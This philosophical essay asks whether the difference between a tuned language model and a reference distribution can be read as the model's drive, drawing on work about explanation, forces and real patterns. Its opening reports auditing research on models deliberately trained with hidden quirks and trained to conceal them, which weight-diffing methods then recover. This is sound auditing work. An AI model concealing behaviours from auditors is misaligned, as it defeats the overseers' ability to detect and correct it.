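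The researchers then kept only the strongest direction in each matrix and asked the resulting model 15 questions about its quirks. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. One of the guesses was right in 85% to 98% of cases for models trained on synthetic documents describing the behavior, but in only 18% to 38% for models trained on example conversations.

A simple change in the weights can produce a complicated change in the output. In one test, the full model gave a vague answer about hedging too much. With only the strongest directions of the weight change kept, its answer was that it might agree too readily with people who claimed certain professional credentials, which was close to its real behavior of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The researchers who ran this test suspect that the strongest direction contains the hidden behavior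 and the weaker ones contain the training to conceal it, but they haven't verified this. Later layers also transform whatever a direction adds, so even one direction can produce a complicated delta in the logits.

The concentration may also be specific to these models. All 56 were trained with LoRA, which limits the number of directions because it freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of additions. When the researchers tried the model with 52 false biases about reward models, the strongest direction revealed none of them, and keeping either two or three directions revealed three. *Watch the Weights* (2025), which uses a related method, found signs of tuning for subjects as different as solving equations, writing marketing strategies and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. So a weight difference can contain many unrelated changes.

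This method can't test the uniform distribution as a reference, since it has no weights, or most unrelated models, since their architectures differ. It would probably favour the version of the model from just before the fine-tuning under study over earlier versions, because subtracting an earlier version's weights would mix in other changes.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that a second method, which amplifies differences in logits, performed as well as keeping the strongest direction. This method also found the hidden behavior without the original model, using a reference with a safety prompt instead.

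## Whether a delta that depends on its reference can be a drive

Transfer, further training and simplicity don't single out one reference. Anyone who wants to call a delta a drive therefore has to answer a short argument:

1. A drive is a state of the model itself, so the model has it whatever we compare the model with.
2. The delta changes when we change the reference, although the model stays the same.
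3. Therefore a delta is not a drive merely because it is a delta.

A delta is a fact about two models, so it can change when only one of them does, just as a girl becomes shorter than her brother when he grows. The film reviewer's delta for "great" against the current base model is +2, and it will stay +2 as long as we mean that particular model. But if a developer retrained the base model and replaced the saved file, the delta against "the base model" would change while the tuned model went on giving the same answers.

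People ask about a model's drives because they want to know what it will do in new situations, and that depends on the model and its circumstances. A hungry dog, for example, looks for food whether we compare it with a fed dog or a starving one. The claim that a drive belongs to the model itself is easier to dispute, because we could define a drive as a difference from some reference, but then knowing a model's drives would no longer help people predict what it will do.

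Another objection is that one model could have several drives. People can want a cigarette and also want to avoid it, so the deltas of +1 and −1 for "fine" might be two conflicting drives. However, for every possible ranking of the four words, some reference gives deltas in that order. If every delta were a drive, the reviewer and every other model that can produce the same words would have a drive towards each of those rankings. Saying that a model had a particular drive would therefore tell us nothing about it.

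A delta could still measure a drive if some further fact connected the two. Philosophers writing about explanation, forces and the reality of beliefs have each described a kind of fact that might connect them.

### Why this rather than that

Lipton's *Making a Difference* discusses a famine in India. A peasant explains it by the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization explains it by the government's failure to store food. They don't have to disagree. The drought may explain why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of stored food may explain why there is one in India rather than in other countries. Lipton calls the alternative that follows "rather than" the foil.

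On this view, each delta corresponds to a legitimate question, just as each attribution baseline does. We can ask why the tuned model outputs "great" more often than the base model does, or why it does so more often than the checkpoint.

But Lipton also argues that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we need a cause in the first case that has no counterpart in the second. Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis, because only Smith had untreated syphilis. If both men had it, Smith's infection would still be a cause of his paresis but would not explain why he developed it and Jones did not.

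A delta of +2 measures the size of a contrast, so it is what needs explaining, and the explanation would be a cause, such as a round of training or something in the weights. In Lipton's example of a race, Johnson's steroids explain why he beat Christie, who took none, but not why he beat another runner who also took them. The foil, meaning the runner Johnson is compared with, determines whether we should mention the steroids, but they are in his blood either way. Likewise, if a drive explained a delta, the model would have that drive whichever reference we chose.

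Lipton's account does give a reason to prefer some references. It resembles Mill's method of difference, which looks for causes by comparing two cases that are alike in every relevant respect but one. Lipton suggests that the ideal comparison would be between Smith, who has paresis, and Smith as he would have been without it. We can't observe that second Smith, so Jones is a substitute for him. A checkpoint from just before a training stage is a good substitute for the tuned model without that stage, because it is an earlier state of the same network. The uniform distribution isn't a network, and Llama is a poor substitute for Gemma because the two differ in so many ways. Lipton leaves open how to treat several differences that work with or against each other.

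To support this reply with evidence from inside a model, researchers would have to find a state that is present in the tuned model but absent from the checkpoint, and show that removing it eliminates the contrast. They would also have to detect that state without running the checkpoint. The drive would then be the state rather than the delta, even though researchers had used the checkpoint to find it.

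### Relative and real

The second part of the contrastive reply is that a quantity can be both relative and real. If a passenger walks forward at 1 meter per second in a train going at 30, their speed is 1 meter per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the track, and both speeds are real.

Changing the frame of reference adds the same velocity to every body, just as changing the reference distribution adds the same correction to every tuned model's delta. The difference between two passengers' velocities stays the same, as does the difference between two models' deltas. We can also give a passenger any velocity by choosing a suitable frame.

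I think this establishes that a delta is real, but not that it is a drive. In Newtonian mechanics, a body can have any velocity without anything pushing it. A push produces acceleration, and observers moving at constant velocity relative to one another all measure the same acceleration. A drive is supposed to push the model towards something, so it should resemble a force more than a velocity.

Some philosophers hold that a body also has a velocity of its own at each instant, which explains why its position changes. Massin (2009) objects in *The Metaphysics of Forces* that a body could then have such a velocity at every instant and never move, and places the burden of proof on those who add this property. Someone who infers a drive from a delta likewise adds an inner state to a relation, and so has the same burden of proof.

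### Whether component forces exist

The problem of the delta has an older counterpart in physics. Suppose gravity pulls a charged particle down with a force of 6 newtons and an electric field pushes it up with 10. The particle accelerates as it would under a single upward force of 4 newtons, called the resultant. An upward force of 104 newtons and a downward force of 100 would give the same resultant, and for any first force we choose, some second force would too. A resultant can therefore be split into two forces in infinitely many ways, just as a tuned distribution can be split into a reference and a delta in infinitely many ways.

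In 1980 the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued that only the resultant force exists. We add forces in our calculations, she wrote, but "Nature does not 'add' forces." Lewis Creary replied in 1981 that the component forces are real and the resultant is a mathematical fiction. But he did not accept every component. Rowbottom reports in *On Component Forces in Physics* that Creary distinguished natural components, which come directly from real physical causes, from those that someone creates by resolving a vector. By this standard the split into 10 and 6 is natural because the field produces one force and the Earth's mass produces the other. If we remove the charge, the downward force of 6 remains. No physical cause in the situation produces a force of 104 or 100.

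The most promising reply to the argument about drives is that, although the algebra permits any split, one split may match parts that have their own sources and can vary separately.

Jessica Wilson (2009), in *The Causal Argument Against Component Forces*, sides with Cartwright but gives a better argument. If the resultant and component forces all existed, the resultant alone and the components together would each be a complete cause of the same acceleration. To avoid this duplication, Wilson rejects the components. She keeps the resultant because Newton's second law relates acceleration to a single force, and because we seem to feel single forces. For example, a person on a spinning fairground ride feels one force against the wall rather than a gravitational and a centrifugal one. She argues that laws about gravity or charge alone can still explain what happens by describing what each influence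 would do in isolation.

The same worry applies to the film reviewer. Its network computes one set of logits, which are enough to produce the probabilities. If someone claims that a prior and a drive also produce them, we need to know where in the network these two causes are.

Massin replies with an example that the resultant force doesn't fully describe. Two equally strong arm wrestlers rest their hands together and then start to push. Nothing moves, and the resultant force on each hand is zero both before and after they start. But once they are pushing, if one hand suddenly disappeared, the other would swing towards the table. Massin concludes that the system has changed and that component forces are the best candidate for what changed. Wilson thinks a change in stored energy could explain the difference instead.

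Mechanisms in a model could cancel each other in a similar way. Suppose tuning creates one mechanism that adds 3 nats to the logit for "fine" and another that subtracts 3. The delta against the model before tuning is zero, just as it would be if tuning had not affected the word. But if a researcher disabled the second mechanism, the odds of "fine" against every other word would rise about twentyfold. A delta can therefore miss existing tendencies as well as suggest nonexistent ones.

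Alastair Wilson (2009), in *Disposition-manifestations and Reference-frames*, defends component forces by changing the frame of reference. When two influences act on a body, a frame that accelerates as the first alone would make the body accelerate makes it appear subject only to the second. Jessica Wilson answers that a suitable frame can make the body appear subject to any force, including none, so this appearance is no reason to believe in the force. Her objection applies equally to the reference that makes the film reviewer seem to favor "awful".

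### Two mechanisms or one

Massin notes in *The Composition of Forces* that writers have long used the addition of forces as a model for desires and motives. One of the paper's examples happens to have the same numbers as a case from the scoring tests. Tybalt pushes Romeo towards a cliff with 20 newtons while Juliet pulls him back with 10, so a net force of 10 newtons carries him over. If we divide responsibility in proportion to force, Tybalt gets 200% and Juliet −100%, which makes no sense. Massin answers that Juliet's pull cancels half of Tybalt's push and the remaining half causes the fall, so Juliet makes a difference to Romeo's acceleration without contributing to it.

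In the scoring case, the reference favored a harmful answer over a refusal by 100 to 1, and tuning reduced this to 10 to 1. In base-10 logarithms, the reference contributes +2 and the delta −1, which leaves +1. The model may contain only a single tendency of +1, rather than a tendency from pretraining toward the harmful answer and an opposing one from tuning.

Massin identifies opposed forces by the tension or pressure they put on a body, which instruments can measure even when the body isn't moving. A body in free fall shows neither. When two horses on opposite banks pull a barge, their pulls can be split into components in infinitely many ways. Massin uses the tension in the barge to pick out one natural split, in which the sideways parts of the pulls stretch the barge and the forward parts move it.

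The corresponding test for a model would be to find two mechanisms and switch each of them off in turn. The results that would best support two separate parts are these:

| Mechanisms left on | Odds of harmful answer to refusal | Base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| The one from pretraining | 100 to 1 | +2 |
| The one from tuning | 1 to 10 | −1 |
| Both | 10 to 1 | +1 |

Each mechanism contributes the same amount whether or not the other is on, so the two contributions add. If this held across many prompts, it would be reasonable to say the model contained two opposed tendencies. If no intervention could separate them, it would be better to describe the model as having a single tendency.

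The experiment could also give an intermediate result. If switching off the mechanism from tuning gave odds of 30 to 1, the mechanism's contribution would be the logarithm of 10/30, or about −0.48. The right reference for measuring it would be the tuned model with that mechanism disabled. The base model would be the right reference only if it behaved like the disabled model, which researchers would have to check. A model with several such mechanisms would have a separate reference for each.

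The mechanisms have to be in the model, because an outside program can vary any delta without changing its reference. For example, many programs let users choose a temperature, a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the delta against the uniform distribution and leaves that reference unchanged, but this doesn't show that the model has a separate part containing everything it knows.

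Even a clean result would not establish a drive, because a mechanism that only adds a fixed greeting could also pass the test.

### The split that predicts best

Another reply doesn't require separate mechanisms. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asks whether beliefs are real and compares them to centers of gravity, which are abstract but useful. He contrasts these with the center of the smallest sphere that can be drawn around all the socks he has ever lost. That point is equally well defined but has no scientific use. The delta between the film reviewer and an unrelated model may likewise be well defined but useless.

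Dennett's criterion for a real pattern comes from data compression. In one example, ten rows of ninety dots form alternating black and white squares, with a few dots changed at random. Sending the color of every dot takes 900 bits. We could instead send the rule for the squares and list the exceptions. Naming one of 900 dots takes just under 10 bits, so listing ten exceptions takes about 100 bits, and the rule takes a few more. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Beliefs and desires similarly let us predict what people will do without tracking everything in their brains.

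The best split would then be the one that best predicts new answers when we replace the delta with a short rule. We can make this replacement because a motive is a summary. Complete deltas can't tell us which reference to choose, because every reference gives back exactly the tuned model's probabilities when we add its complete delta.

In the film example, the delta against the base model fits the rule "favor positive words, and strong ones most". It multiplies the reference's probabilities for "great", "fine", "dull" and "awful" by 4, 2, 1/2 and 1/4. Suppose a new prompt asks for one word about a restaurant, and the base model gives these words probabilities of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. After rescaling, the rule predicts about 39%, 39%, 20% and 2%. If we instead carry over the delta against the uniform distribution, the prediction is 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%, the same as for the film. We could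 check which prediction is better against the tuned model's real answers. If one reference kept giving better predictions on new prompts, that would be some reason to prefer it.

However, selecting for prediction alone has the same weakness as searching for the smallest delta. It favors a checkpoint from the last minutes of training, or the tuned model itself paired with the rule "change nothing", which leaves no motive to describe.

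Dennett's examples also suggest that we may not need a reference distribution. Someone who predicts that a friend will take an umbrella doesn't start from how likely an earlier version of the friend was to take one. In the coin test, a person who knew only that the tuned model preferred harmless tasks could predict that it would favor "heads". If such predictions kept succeeding in new settings, they would be evidence for a preference in Dennett's sense, even though no reference distribution had been subtracted. Evidence from inside the model could strengthen the case. For example, a single internal signal might track how strongly the model leaned towards harmless tasks in many contexts, which would explain why a description as short as "prefers harmless tasks" predicted its choices.

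In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) objects to Dennett's criterion for real patterns. Any set of data can be split into a pattern and a remainder in infinitely many ways, and McAllister argues that neither short descriptions nor successful predictions can separate the real patterns from the rest, so if any pattern is real, all of them are.

McAllister's example of sea level is more encouraging for deltas than that conclusion. Oceanographers attribute the bulge at the equator to the Earth's rotation, and a difference of about 150 meters between Iceland and Sri Lanka to uneven gravity. Smaller patterns come from tides, currents and wind. Each pattern leaves a different remainder, and several of these remainders are worth having. Deltas against the base model and against the SFT checkpoint could likewise both reflect real changes. But the oceanographers' patterns are convincing because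 we know about rotation and gravity from other evidence. If every pattern counted equally, the film reviewer's supposed liking for "awful" would be as real as its enthusiasm.

### Rubin's result about choices

There is also a mathematical limit on what behavior can reveal. In standard decision theory, a person chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Leonard Savage and others proved that if someone's choices satisfy certain axioms, those choices can be represented by a utility function and a separate set of probabilities. In 1987 the statistician Herman Rubin tried to assume as little as possible and found that utility and probability could no longer be separated.

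Wechsler (1991), in *Rationality in Rubin's Sense*, explains the result. For each state of the world i, such as rain or dry weather, the person has a conditional utility uᵢ(a) for every action a. Rubin's axioms imply that the person acts as if maximizing

U(a) = Σ wᵢ uᵢ(a)

Choices alone don't determine the weights wᵢ, which look like probabilities. Multiplying a weight by any positive number cᵢ and dividing the utility by cᵢ leaves their product unchanged.

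For example, suppose Ana thinks there is a 50% chance of rain, and taking an umbrella is worth 3 units to her if it rains and −1 if it doesn't. Ben thinks there is a 75% chance of rain, and taking an umbrella is worth 2 units to him if it rains and −2 if it doesn't. Multiplying each probability by its utility gives 1.5 for rain and −0.5 for dry weather for both of them, so both take the umbrella. If their utilities for all other actions differ by the same factors, they will make the same choice in every situation that depends on these two kinds of weather. An observer couldn't tell from their choices whether Ana thinks rain is less likely than Ben does or minds getting wet more.

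Wechsler reports Rubin's explanation for this. Combining the utilities for several possible states is formally like combining the utilities of several people, and there is no general way to compare one person's scale with another's. Rubin doesn't think this makes the person choosing irrational, because they still maximize U. The weaker axioms don't imply a separation, though we can add an axiom that forces it.

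A prior-plus-delta decomposition has the same structure:

weight × utility = (c × weight) × (utility / c)

reference × exp(delta) = (c × reference) × (exp(delta) / c)

Written in logarithms, the second line is the rule for changing the reference. The product is fixed in both cases, and we can move any positive factor from one term to the other.

The delta is even less constrained than Rubin's utilities. In the umbrella example, c can differ between rain and dry weather, but it is the same for every action in a given kind of weather, so no choice of c could make Ana prefer to get wet. In the decomposition, c can differ for every answer, so a change of reference can reverse the order of two answers. Rubin's observer can't separate belief from desire but does learn which action the person prefers in each state. We can't learn even which answer is preferred from a delta without a named reference.

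In another respect, we are better off with a model than with a person, whose prior we can't observe directly. Wechsler describes a disagreement about whether people even know their own priors. Bruno de Finetti held that a prior is an actual belief that the person who has it must know, whereas Rubin thought that people don't know their own true utility function. A developer who has saved the base checkpoint can run it on any prompt and get its exact probabilities. If those probabilities are the reference, there is only one delta.

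But this fixes the reference without showing that it is the tuned model's prior. Suppose we found Ana's diary from ten years ago, in which she put the chance of rain at 50%. If we assumed that she still believed this, we could work out her utilities from her choices, but we couldn't learn from the diary whether she does. The base checkpoint is likewise an exact record of an earlier state, and the tuned model may or may not still contain the base model's predictions as a separate part. Researchers could look for a signal inside the tuned model from which they can read the base model's log-probabilities, then alter it and see whether the tuned model's answers change as they would if its prior had changed. If they did, we would have a reason to choose the base model as the reference that we don't have for any other distribution in the film example.
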